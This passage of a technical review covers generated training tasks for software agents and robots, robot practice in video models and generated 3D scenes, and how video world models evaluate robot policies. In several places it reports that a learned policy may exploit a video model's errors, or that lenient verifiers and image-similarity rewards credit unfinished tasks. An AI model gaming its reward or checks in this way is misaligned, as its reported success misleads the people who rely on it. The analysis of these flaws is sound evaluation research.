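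CrossEnv's percentage gains correspond to small numbers of tasks. On DeepPlanning, the rise from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent means going from 2 to 13 tasks out of 120. The gain is about 3 tasks out of 375 on τ²-bench, 7 out of 100 on VitaBench and 18 out of 195 on Claw-Eval.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from combining services. They trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on tasks that each used a single service and the other on tasks that used several. The multi-service model scored 20.0 per cent on Claw-Eval, and the single-service model scored 15.4. On DeepPlanning they differed by about one task. In CrossEnv's own environments, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate by 28 points on pairs of services that had appeared together in training, and by 16 points on new pairs of familiar services. This suggests that some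 of the skill carried over to new combinations, but the test included no unfamiliar services.

CrossEnv's curriculum is a fixed sequence that doesn't adapt to the agent. It starts with tasks that use one service, then two, then three or more, then services from different kinds of business, and ends with tasks where the agent has to ask the user for missing information. Training in this order worked better than training on a random mixture of the same tasks for a similar amount of computing time. The two runs also differed in batch size and other settings, so Yu and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to the order.

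### An audit of 144 tasks

Yu and colleagues examined 100 finished CrossEnv tasks, and every reference solution passed. In further tests on some of these tasks, leaving out a required step always prevented full marks, while changing the order of harmless look-ups never did. These tests all start from the reference solution, so they can't show whether the instruction makes sense or whether the verifier would accept a different but equally good solution.

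In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) had people evaluate the generated tasks. Their agents practise in real programs, such as the LibreOffice office suite and the Thunderbird email client, so only the tasks are generated. An agent first explores the program and looks through documents collected from the web. GPT-5 then writes tasks from recordings of this activity. After each round of training, GPT-5 makes the easy tasks harder, varies the medium ones and breaks the hard ones into smaller steps.

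The evaluators looked at 144 tasks, spread evenly over six programs and the rounds of training. They judged 94 per cent valid, meaning that the task was meaningful and an agent could carry it out, and the other eight or nine invalid. With a sample this size, the true rate of invalid tasks could plausibly be from 3 to 11 per cent. Each round has 256 tasks for each program, so about 15 of them would be invalid at the observed rate.

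Xue and colleagues' curriculum cannot directly recognise impossible tasks. An agent that fails every attempt at an impossible task has the same success rate as it would if it failed every attempt at a very hard one, so GPT-5 breaks the task into smaller steps for the next round. Some of those steps may be useful practice, but others may be impossible for the same reason. A language model also decides whether each attempt succeeded. It agreed with human evaluators on 93.7 per cent of 288 attempts, but they judged about one in 18 of the attempts it passed to be failures. Any pass on an impossible task is a mistake, and training then reinforces whatever the agent did.

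The method worked well despite these faults. In LibreOffice's presentation program, one agent's success rate rose from 31.1 to 40.7 per cent. The agent reached 36.4 per cent when new tasks were written at random in each round, without feedback, so the adaptive curriculum contributed a little under half of the gain.

### What the two-of-five rule removes

CrossEnv's rule of two successes in five attempts should remove nearly all impossible tasks, but it also removes many valid ones. If the testing agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of keeping the task is

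$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - (1-p)^5 - 5p(1-p)^4$$

The second term is the chance that all five attempts fail, and the third is the chance that exactly one succeeds. The table compares this with WildAWM's rule, assuming for simplicity that hints make no difference and that all of WildAWM's agents are equally good.

| Success rate p | Kept by CrossEnv's rule | Kept by WildAWM's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 26% |
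| 10% | 8% | 47% |
| 20% | 26% | 73% |
| 50% | 81% | 86% |
| 90% | over 99% | 27% |

Suppose a pipeline produces 900 valid tasks, 300 each at success rates of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. CrossEnv's rule keeps about 24 of the hardest tasks, 244 of the middle group and all 300 of the easiest. The hardest tasks' share of the set falls from a third to 4 per cent.

This rule is a poor trade-off for reinforcement learning because it mainly discards harder tasks, from which the agent has more to gain. Tasks with success rates of 10 and 90 per cent are equally likely to give a useful mixture of successes and failures, and DreamGym's variance rule treats them equally.

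CrossEnv requires two successes because a single one may be false. Suppose a broken task's checks wrongly pass 5 per cent of attempts. Requiring one success in five attempts would keep this task 23 per cent of the time, while CrossEnv's rule keeps it 2 per cent of the time. But CrossEnv's rule also keeps only 8 per cent of valid tasks with a 10 per cent success rate, while requiring one success would keep 41 per cent. WildAWM can accept a single success because three judges must agree that it is real. Neither rule helps much against a verifier that is consistently too lenient, because attempts often pass it. Both pipelines also aim to discard impossible tasks, so agents don't learn from either to decline them.

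More attempts would keep more of the hard tasks. With 20 attempts and the same requirement of two successes, a task with a 10 per cent success rate survives 61 per cent of the time, but a broken task that passes 5 per cent of attempts survives 26 per cent of the time. More attempts also use more tokens (word fragments). On WildAWM's long tasks, one attempt takes about 4 million tokens of input, so 20 attempts would use more than the 70 million that the generator reads to produce an accepted task.

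Giving models hints is an easier way to tell hard tasks from impossible ones. GPT-6 Astra failed 27 per cent of WildAWM's held-out tasks in all eight attempts. When Wang and colleagues gave hints to three weaker open models, each task they tested was solved by at least one of the models, which suggests that few of the tasks Astra failed were broken.

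## Training robots in generated video and generated 3D scenes

Robots face a bigger change when they leave training than software agents do. A simulated database works much like a real one, so a verifier can confirm that an agent cancelled the right booking. But a real cup may be heavier or more slippery than the cups a robot learned to lift in a generated kitchen, and only a test on hardware can show whether the practice helped.

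Researchers have used generated video and 3D scenes to train robots in three ways. A robot's policy can learn by trial and error inside a video model, imitate generated videos of a robot at work, or practise in a generated 3D scene that a physics engine runs. Each approach has improved a physical robot's performance, mostly at short tasks such as putting one object on another. The studies used different robots and tasks, so their success rates don't show which approach is best.

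### RoboScape-R: two video models and a goal image

The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes video models that follow an instruction from those that predict the result of a robot's actions. A policy can learn from its mistakes only in a model that responds to its actions. *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model of each kind.

Practice starts from a camera image of a scene and an instruction, for example to put a green pepper on a plate. The paper doesn't say that these starting images are generated. The instruction-following model generates a video of the task frame by frame and estimates at each frame whether the task is complete. When the estimate passes a threshold, the program saves that frame as the goal image.

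The program then returns to the starting image, and the policy chooses an arm movement. The second model predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the movement, and also estimates whether the task is complete. According to the paper's pseudocode, the reward for the step is

$$R_t = \alpha\, S_t + (1-\alpha)\,\text{sim}(x_t, x_{\text{goal}})$$

where S is 1 if the second model's completion estimate passes its threshold and 0 otherwise. The other term measures how similar the predicted frame is to the goal image, and α sets the balance. If α is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.8, the step earns 0.4 before completion and 0.9 at completion. The policy keeps acting on predicted frames, and PPO, one of the algorithms used with DreamGym, then updates it using the rewards.

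The similarity term gives the policy some guidance before its first success, and nobody has to write a new reward for each task. But a pepper hovering just above the plate looks almost the same as one resting on it, so an image comparison can give an unfinished task a nearly perfect score.

Tang and colleagues ran the experiment without real demonstrations or a real robot. They combined 20 objects, two containers and two tables into 80 scenes in ManiSkill, a hand-built simulator. A motion planner produced 1,000 runs of each of four tasks in every scene, and half of the runs were deliberately imperfect. The video models learned from 80 per cent of the scenes. The researchers then tested the trained policies in ManiSkill. The table gives the percentage success rates in new scenes for OpenVLA, a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

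| Task | Imitation only | Practice in ManiSkill | Practice in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 47.5 | 54.5 | 84.1 |
| Push | 84.0 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Pull | 12.5 | 39.6 | 85.8 |
| Move to a target | 24.5 | 41.5 | 82.1 |

In familiar scenes, the two kinds of practice gave nearly equal averages of 93 and 95 per cent. The gap in new scenes was large because the policy in ManiSkill practised in one scene, while the policy in the video model practised in several. ManiSkill could have provided more scenes too, since it provided the ones the video models learned from. The result is therefore good evidence that varied practice helps, but little evidence that a video model is the best place for it.

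The evidence for the shared reward is stronger. A policy that practised two tasks at once in ManiSkill, with a separate hand-written reward for each, got worse at moving objects to a target. Its success rate fell from 77 to 64 per cent with a pepper and from 79 to 62.5 per cent with a peach. When the policy practised in the video model instead, both rates rose to about 85 per cent.

The video model stays stable for only about 300 frames, or 12 seconds at the frame rate of its training videos. Tang and colleagues say this rules out long tasks such as folding clothes.

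### World-Gymnast on real robot arms

Sharma and colleagues' policy first learned by imitation from BridgeData V2, a public collection of tens of thousands of recorded robot runs, and then practised in the video model without any new real runs. The researchers tested it on real WidowX arms, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks that it had not practised in the video model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

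| Task | Imitation only | Practice in a hand-built simulator | Practice in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the aubergine in the blue sink | 4 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the aubergine in the yellow basket | 8 | 40 | 78 |

Practice in the video model raised the average from about 29 to 68 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the hand-built simulator. The policy trained in the simulator had the advantage of practising in copies of the four test set-ups. However, the two policies also had different practice tasks and rewards (the simulator gave partial credit), so the gap doesn't come only from the source of the images.

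Trial and error mattered too. The researchers also had the original policy act in the video model, kept the runs that a vision-language model judged successful, and trained the policy to imitate them along with the real data. This barely changed the average of 29 per cent. They suggest the policy may have learned from hallucinated physics and from runs wrongly marked as successes.

A robot can also practise for the specific scene it will work in. After practising in the video model with one image of each test scene and the instructions, the policy closed the real drawer in every attempt, up from 62 per cent, but it generally got worse at the other tasks. In another experiment, the researchers updated the video model with recordings from the real arms, and further practice brought the drawer-closing rate to 95 per cent. *WAM-RL* (2026) also trains both the policy and the world model, whereas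 most earlier work of this kind mainly improved the policy.

The evidence that generated tasks help is weaker. Adding toy dinosaurs and other clutter to the starting images raised the success rate from 74 to 78 per cent, and adding four new instructions for objects already in view raised it to 81 per cent. But Sharma and colleagues measured these gains in the same video model they used to train the policy, so the policy may partly have learned to exploit that model's errors.

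### DreamGen: imitating a video of a new task

In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used an instruction-following video model to create demonstrations. The model only has to show a robot doing the task correctly. It doesn't have to respond to a robot's movements, because the robot being trained never acts inside it.

The researchers started with 2,884 real demonstrations, in which people remotely controlled a GR1 humanoid robot to pick up and put down objects in one laboratory. They further trained an existing video model on these recordings so that it learned how the robot looks and moves. They then gave the model a photograph of a scene and an instruction for something the robot had never done, such as watering flowers, and it generated a video of the robot doing it.

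A generated video doesn't include the commands that would make a robot perform the movements shown. To infer them, the researchers used the real demonstrations, whose movements had been recorded, to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts the robot's movements between two frames. The network works from the images alone, without the instruction. The researchers ran it along the generated video one step at a time to label the video with predicted movements. They then trained the policy, NVIDIA's GR00T N1, to produce these movements from the images and the instruction.

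DreamGen also tested latent actions, which are compact codes for what changes between two frames. A network can learn these codes from video alone, as Genie did, and the videos can show people instead of robots. DreamDojo, a later NVIDIA world model, learned this way from 44,000 hours of first-person human video, according to The Decoder. In DreamGen, latent actions and the inverse dynamics model worked about equally well as a supplement to real demonstrations. But a policy that learns only from generated videos needs movements the robot can carry out, so the main experiments used the inverse dynamics model.

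For each of 14 new behaviours in the familiar laboratory, the policy was trained on 50 generated videos and no real demonstrations. Its average score on the real robot was 43.2 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for a policy trained only on the real pick-and-place demonstrations. On 13 tasks in new environments, some of them new behaviours and others variants of picking and placing, the average rose from 0 to 28.5 per cent. The video model was given only photographs of the new environments, so the robot needed no real practice there.

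These scores are from ten attempts each and include partial credit. In the pouring task, for example, picking up the bottle earns half a point. The score for pouring rose from 40 to 55 per cent, but a robot that picked up the bottle every time and poured only once would also score 55. The robot scored much higher at watering flowers (95 per cent) and hitting a keyboard (90) than at opening a microwave (23) or closing a lunchbox (10).

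Real demonstrations were usually more useful than generated videos where the researchers could collect them. On four harder tasks (hammering, wiping, folding and stacking), the GR1 scored 37 per cent with 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task, 46 per cent with generated videos added, and 69 per cent with 100 real demonstrations and no generated videos. A small arm called the SO-100 was an exception, averaging 45.5 per cent on two tasks with a few real recordings and generated videos, and 38 per cent with the full set of real recordings.

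In a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks, a policy trained on 30 demonstrations per task succeeded 17 per cent of the time. Adding 240,000 runs generated with DreamGen raised this to 23 per cent, while training on 100 demonstrations per task without generated runs gave 32 per cent. Generating the runs took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics cards. DreamGen is therefore most useful for tasks and places where nobody has collected demonstrations.

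Errors in the videos seem to limit the results more than errors in the inferred movements. When Jang and colleagues replayed inferred movements in a simulator, they traced most of the problems to the videos. A policy that imitates a video in which the hand misses the handle learns the same mistake. In the same team's separate benchmark of video models, people judged that the best model followed the instruction in only about three-quarters of its videos of new behaviours.

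NVIDIA used a later version of this approach to generate training data for GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, and estimates that collecting the data by hand would have taken nearly three months. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes a newer design, the world action model, which builds the policy on a video model. It predicts the video and the movements together, so it doesn't need a separate model to infer the movements afterwards.

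### Why contact and soft objects are difficult for video models

Whether a robot can hold a mug depends on forces that a camera can't see. Suppose a gripper presses on a mug of mass m from both sides with force N, and the coefficient of friction is μ. The mug stays in the gripper if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram mug weighs about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5, a gripping force of 2.9 newtons is enough, but if a glossy glaze lowers μ to 0.3, the gripper needs 4.9 newtons. A robot that squeezes with 4 newtons lifts the first mug and drops the second. The two attempts may look identical until the mug starts to slip, so a video model has to guess the outcome from the mug's appearance.

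A small error at the moment of contact can also have a large effect. If the model places a finger 2 millimetres too far to the left, the gripper may push the mug over instead of grasping it, and every later frame follows from that mistake. The robot's fingers also often hide the point of contact from the camera.

Soft objects can take far more shapes than rigid ones. Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, but every part of a towel can move separately, and a folded towel hides most of its surface. A video model can generate a plausible fold without keeping track of the layers underneath, so the video may not show what would happen if a robot pulled one corner.

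Plausible video is sometimes enough for DreamGen, because the robot only needs a rough example of the movement. The robot's score rose from 27 to 37 per cent for folding and from 37 to 49 per cent for wiping up liquid. Training by trial and error inside a video model is more vulnerable to the model's mistakes, because the policy may learn to exploit them.

### A hundred generated scenes in a physics engine

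A physics engine calculates contact from explicit shapes, masses and friction coefficients. Generative models can now automate much of building its scenes.

*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang et al., 2026) generated 100 tabletop scenes. GPT-4o turns an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder" into a plan that lists the objects, their positions and some distractors. EmbodiedGen, a 3D generator, creates the objects and background, and GPT-4o rejects physically implausible scenes. ManiSkill then simulates the physics. A rule checks the objects' positions to decide whether the robot succeeded, so the reward doesn't depend on a model's interpretation of a video.

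The policy was trained first by imitation learning on BridgeData V2 and then by reinforcement learning in the generated scenes. Choi and colleagues tested it on a real WidowX arm in 12 scenes, with ten attempts at each. Its success rate was 75 per cent, up from 21.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. Some of the test objects had not been used in the reinforcement learning, including a screwdriver that the robot had to put in the right place. The policy failed all ten attempts at that task before reinforcement learning and succeeded in five afterwards.

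The researchers also varied the number of practice scenes, but tested the effect only in simulation. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is for scenes that people arranged with objects from a different 3D generator.

| Practice scenes | New EmbodiedGen scenes | Scenes with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 3 made by hand | 36.5 | 38.4 |
| 1 generated | 53.2 | 42.7 |
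| 3 generated | 61.3 | 50.0 |
| 10 generated | 72.4 | 58.2 |
| 50 generated | 77.9 | 63.3 |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because the test objects came from neither source of practice scenes. Training on three generated scenes gave better results than training on three handmade ones. Adding more generated scenes improved results further, although most of the gain came from the first 25 to 50. All the runs used the same amount of computation, so with more scenes the policy had less practice in each one.

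The real-world tests don't separate the effect of the generated scenes from the effect of reinforcement learning. Practice in three handmade scenes might also have raised the 21.7 per cent considerably. The paper describes no adaptive curriculum. GPT-4o can control how many distractors a scene contains, but the robot's results don't determine which scenes GPT-4o designs next.

### World Labs: from a real task to a simulation and back

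World Labs, which develops models that generate 3D scenes, acquired the robotics firm SceniX in July 2026. A week later, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presented the two companies' real-to-sim-to-real system. The system captures a real task, including the robot, cameras, objects and demonstrations, and reconstructs it as an interactive simulation. To check the reconstruction, World Labs runs the same sequence of movements in the simulation and on the real robot and compares the results. The system then varies the lighting, clutter, camera position, physical properties and arrangement of the objects to create thousands of practice situations.

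World Labs says that it trained robot policies this way with "zero real-world training data" and then ran them on several types of real robot. In five one-hour runs, the robots worked without human intervention. They routed a power cord around a refrigerator, plugged and unplugged cables, moved test tubes, and picked individual markers and pencils out of clutter. The "zero" claim covers only the data used to train the policies, and the system still uses real demonstrations to reconstruct the task.

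An hour of cable handling is impressive, particularly because cables bend in ways that simple models can't capture. But World Labs doesn't report success rates for these policies, results from before the training or the number of other attempts. It also doesn't say how much the test settings differed from the ones it had reconstructed. The runs show that skill can transfer from a simulation to the corresponding real task, which is easier than transfer to an unfamiliar room.

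*From Seeing to Simulating* (2026) reports results for a related method. Lu, Shen and colleagues used Marble, World Labs' scene generator, to turn a 360-degree photograph of a room into two matching 3D versions. One is made of Gaussian splats, millions of small coloured blobs that together look like a photograph from many angles. The other is a mesh, a surface of connected polygons that the physics engine uses to calculate collisions. The researchers then changed the room with prompts such as "a kitchen with wooden textures" and added movable objects from a library.

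They trained a policy by imitation, with no reinforcement learning, and tested it on two real SO-101 arms. The three tasks were setting tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth. The table shows average success rates (%) over 60 attempts, 20 per task. A "copy" is a simulation of the original scene, and "variations" are the edited scenes and objects.

| Demonstrations used in training | New scenes | New objects |
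|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 33 | 27 |
| 100 real | 37 | 35 |
| 50 in the copy | 33 | 25 |
| 50 real and 50 in the copy | 33 | 35 |
| 50 in the copy and 50 in variations | 43 | 35 |
| 50 real and 100 in the copy and variations | 57 | 50 |

Demonstrations in the simulated copy were about as useful as real ones. With 100 simulated demonstrations added to the 50 real ones, the robot succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts in new scenes, up from 20. This set gave the best results, but it was both the largest and the most varied, and Lu and colleagues didn't test 150 real demonstrations or 150 without variations. With 100 demonstrations in total, the mixture of real and simulated data beat real data alone by only four successes in new scenes, which could be chance. On the tableware task, when they added 1,000 demonstrations from varied scenes to the 50 real ones, success with both a new scene and new objects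 rose from 10 to 85 per cent.

### What the physics engine gains and gives up

A physics engine keeps track of objects that are out of view, and a run in one can last much longer than 12 seconds. Scoring is also more reliable, because a program can read the objects' positions.

But a person or program has to supply everything the engine uses in its calculations. Marble's rooms are static, so a robot can't open a cupboard in the generated kitchen unless the researchers replace it with a working model. Lu and colleagues' library contains hinged objects with joint limits, and they use different calculation methods for clothes, soft food and liquids. Choi and colleagues limited their experiments to picking and placing, mainly because EmbodiedGen couldn't reliably generate objects for other tasks.

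More recent systems try to generate the working parts too. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), an AI agent describes each object's shape, joints and soft surfaces by writing and refining scripts for the 3D program Blender. It then checks the scene by rendering it and running the simulation. In *Atlas* (2026), World Labs introduced a new scene model that it says supports its robotics work.

Better images don't reveal an object's friction or weight. A physics engine computes a precise result even from a wrong friction coefficient, so a policy may learn a grip that works only in the simulation. Varying the coefficient between practice runs helps, because the policy must find a grip that works over a range of values. If the simulated mugs have coefficients from 0.3 to 0.6, the robot learns to squeeze hard enough for the most slippery mug. It may still drop a wet mug with a coefficient of 0.2, and the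 extra force could crush a paper cup.

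## Testing robots in the Veo video model: altered scenes and safety hazards

Before a robot works in someone's kitchen, its developers need to know whether it will drop a wet mug or crush a paper cup. Trials on real robots are the most reliable way to find out, but they are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. Some trials are also too dangerous to run, such as those with a person's hand in the robot's way.

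*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested robot policies in generated video and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The video model predicted well which policies were better and which scene changes hurt performance most. But its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, and the evidence that it can find safety hazards consists of a few striking examples.

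### From a photograph to a scored video

The robot in these tests, an ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras: one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist. The video model is Veo 2, Google's general video generator, which the team trained further on recordings of robots at work. It predicts what all four cameras will show as the arms move, given the current camera images and a series of commanded robot poses.

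To test a policy in an altered scene, the team starts with an overhead photograph of a real table. An image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, changes the photograph according to a written request, for example by adding a pink brush. This edit changes only the overhead view, so a second version of Veo generates matching views for the other three cameras. The team also changes the instruction, so that the robot has to put the brush, rather than a banana, in the bowl.

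The policy receives the four images and the instruction, and plans a second of movement as 50 commands. The video model predicts the resulting images, and the policy then responds to them. After 8 seconds of video, a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. The four views have to stay consistent, because if the brush is to the left of the bowl in one view and to the right in another, the policy may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill.

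The team describes the video model's inputs as images and poses, without the instruction, the same precaution as in the Genie 3 trial with SIMA. Without this precaution, a video model that follows instructions can appear to complete an impossible task by inventing missing objects or changing the scene, as *RoboTrustBench* (2026) shows.

### Eight policies in ordinary scenes

The first tests used unedited scenes similar to those in the training data of both the policies and the video model. The team compared eight versions of one policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. It also varied some instructions by rewording, misspelling or translating them, or by making them more or less specific. The team ran the resulting 80 combinations of scene and instruction both in the video model and on real robots.

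The video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. The real rates are also affected by chance. If each policy had one real trial per combination, the measured rate for a policy that succeeds half the time would have a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. Two policies that truly differ by 10 points would then be ranked in the wrong order about one time in ten. A fair score should therefore penalise a simulator less for swapping two nearly equal policies than for swapping a good one and a bad one.

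### Mean maximum rank violation

The team used a score of this kind. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) had introduced it for hand-built simulators in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, arguing that a simulator can be useful without reproducing real success rates, as long as it helps developers choose the better policy. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation r, is 1 when predicted and real rates lie on a rising straight line. But r can be lower even when the simulator ranks the policies correctly, and small amounts of noise can change it a lot when the policies are nearly equal. Ordinary rank correlation counts a swap between two nearly equal policies as heavily as a swap between two very different ones.

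Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) weights each mistake by the real difference between the two policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} V(i,j)$$

V(i, j) is the difference between the real success rates of policies i and j if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and 0 if it ranks them correctly. The formula averages each policy's largest violation over all n policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

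The table applies this to three invented policies and two invented simulators.

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Worst violation | Simulator 2 | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

Simulator 1 swaps Y and Z, whose real success rates differ by 0.10, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 = 0.07. Simulator 2 swaps X and Y, whose real success rates differ by 0.20, so its MMRV is 0.13. Rank correlation would give both simulators the same score, but a developer who relied on Simulator 2 would choose Y over X and get a real success rate 20 percentage points lower.

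Simulator 2's predictions are still closer to the truth, with an average error of 13 points compared with 35 for Simulator 1. A low MMRV therefore doesn't mean the predicted success rates are accurate. MMRV also can't exceed the gap between the best and worst policies, so it is always small when the policies perform about equally well.

### Four changes to the scene

The team then edited the scenes by adding one of four things: a red, green or blue cloth as a new background; a small soft toy as a distractor; a larger soft toy, 10 to 12 inches tall, also as a distractor; or a new object for the robot to handle, such as a teacup or a toy jeep. The toys and new objects were absent from the policies' training data, but Veo's general training videos probably included similar things. The team checked the predictions by rebuilding the edited scenes as closely as it could with matching props.

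For the policy that did best in the ordinary tests, the video model predicted that distractors would do the least harm, a new background more, and a new object the most. Across the four changes, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The predicted ranking was therefore good but not perfect. An MMRV of 0.06 could result, for example, from swapping two changes whose real success rates differed by 12 points.

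A correlation based on four points is weak evidence by itself, because four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or higher about 7 per cent of the time. But the team also compared five policies under each change, and predicted success again correlated strongly with real success, especially for backgrounds and distractors. With new objects, all five policies did badly, so the tests could hardly distinguish between them.

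The videos can also reveal why a policy fails. Many failures with new objects happened because the robot reached for a more familiar one. When told to put the pink brush in the bowl, for example, it reached for the banana. A video model can show this mistake without simulating a grasp accurately, because the arm heads for the wrong object before the grasp begins. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier method that also edited photographs of scenes, but predicted performance from how unusual the first image was. That method didn't simulate the attempt, so it couldn't show which object the robot would reach for.

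### Success rates that are too low

The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones in both the ordinary and the altered scenes. The team doesn't establish why, but reports that the video model has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Errors like this can make a good grasp fail in the video.

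A video model's errors can vary by policy, which makes them harder to correct. If every prediction were 20 points too low, the ranking would still be right, and a few real trials could reveal the correction. In *PrimeSim* (2026), however, a publicly available video model with extra training underestimated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, while its average error over all eight was 8 points. PrimeSim's own world model ranked all eight correctly with an average error of 2.8 points, so large underestimates are avoidable. But that test compared the predictions with results from a hand-built simulator, which is probably easier to imitate than a real robot.

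An unfamiliar policy can cause the opposite error, as in WorldGym's test with random noise. The first version of the WorldGym paper, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), took the true success rates from LIBERO, the hand-built simulator also used for PrimeSim. The table gives the averages for the original policy and for three levels of noise.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
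|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 42% |
| Least noise | 9% | 50% |
| More noise | 6% | 28% |
| Most noise | 0% | 12% |

The video model ranked the three noisy policies correctly, so their MMRV is 0, even though it overestimated the first one's success rate by 41 points. Including the original policy raises the MMRV to 0.29, because the video model predicts a success rate of 42 per cent for it and 50 per cent for a policy that almost always fails. That difference is within the margin of error, but the predictions don't show that the original policy is almost 60 points better.

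The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video model. This is a reason for caution about the Veo results, since all eight policies were versions of the same design.

### SC3-Eval, RoboFQE and other evaluators of 2026

Later studies have tried to make video evaluators more reliable over longer runs. Ma and colleagues analyzed 324,000 generated segments and concluded that it matters more for an evaluator to follow the robot's commands faithfully over a long run than to produce realistic-looking frames.

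Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, built this check into the test. Their video model can also infer the robot's movements from the frames, like DreamGen's inverse dynamics model. During a test, the program compares the inferred movements a′ with the commanded movements a over a block of l steps:

$$U = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\|a_i - a'_i\|$$

The program stops the run if U exceeds a threshold, because the video then no longer shows what the robot was told to do. Without this rule, the correlation with real success fell from 0.93 to 0.87, and MMRV rose from 0.12 to 0.15.

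In each attempt, the robots had up to 20 seconds to clear a table by putting utensils in one container and rubbish in another. People scored the real and generated videos without knowing which were which. The correlation between the real and generated scores was 0.98 for the familiar task and 0.87 for a version with the two destinations swapped, which was absent from the video model's training data.

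These correlations look better than they should because Tseng and colleagues scored each policy separately on choosing the right object, lifting it and placing it, and treated each score as a data point. All seven policies were much better at choosing than at placing. Based on the paper's real-world results, a predictor that gave every policy the same average score for each skill could reach a correlation of 0.76. The overall correlation of 0.93 is still clearly better, but it is fairer to compare it with 0.76 than with zero.

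*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports that another evaluator, HF-WM, reached a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 on six real-robot policies. But this was an easier test, because HF-WM received the movements that each policy had made on the real robot, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. Recorded movements may also reveal the result, since a robot that has dropped a cup may reach down for it again. In SC3-Eval's swapped task, replaying recorded movements gave a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.87 when the policies reacted to the video.

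Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFQE*, avoid generating video. They train a network, Q, on recorded attempts to estimate the chance of eventual success from a camera image and a movement. At the end of a recording, the network's target is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At every earlier step, the target is

$$y_t = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q(x_{t+1}, a')\right]$$

where x is what the policy observes, a′ is the movement that the policy π would choose at the next recorded step, and γ is a discount factor. This passes information about success back from the end of each recording to the beginning. The policy's predicted success is then the average of Q over the starting images.

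This method has a large advantage on long tasks, where errors in generated video accumulate. In one simulated test, a robot had to complete five chores in a row and succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts. RoboFQE predicted 54 per cent. Three video evaluators each predicted 0, although two of them were almost exactly right about the first chore.

Deng and colleagues also compared the methods on a real robot arm that stacked blocks. The table shows their results and those of the other evaluators.

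| Evaluator | Real-robot test | Policies | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | Four changes to the scene | 1 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| SC3-Eval | Clearing a table | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| SC3-Eval | Same, destinations swapped | 3 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| HF-WM | Replayed movements | 6 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| RoboFQE | Stacking blocks | 3 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Ctrl-World | Stacking blocks | 3 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Cosmos 2.5-AC | Stacking blocks | 3 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
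| WorldGym | Stacking blocks | 3 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Only the last four rows are directly comparable, because the other tests used different robots, tasks and policies. Even those four rows cover only three policies, too few to rank the evaluators precisely. WorldGym did poorly here, although *WorldGym* reports a high correlation in its own tests. In this test, the model had only 250 recordings to adapt to the block-stacking robot, and the attempts were long, at about 500 steps.

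RoboFQE is less suited to the altered scenes in the Veo study because it needs recordings that cover the situations a policy will reach. Deng and colleagues haven't shown that it can rank policies on tasks absent from those recordings. It also produces a number instead of a video, so a developer can't watch the robot reach for the banana or touch someone's hand.

### Generated hazards

The Gemini Robotics Team used the same editing method to look for unsafe behaviour. It generated scenes paired with requests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro filter them. Each scene had to contain a hazard, such as a knife, a hot object or a full glass, and the danger had to depend on both the picture and the request. The situation also had to be ambiguous, as when the request is "Pick up the bottle" and one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. Other scenes had an unsafe place to put something down, an object the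 robot had to hold in a particular way, or a person within reach.

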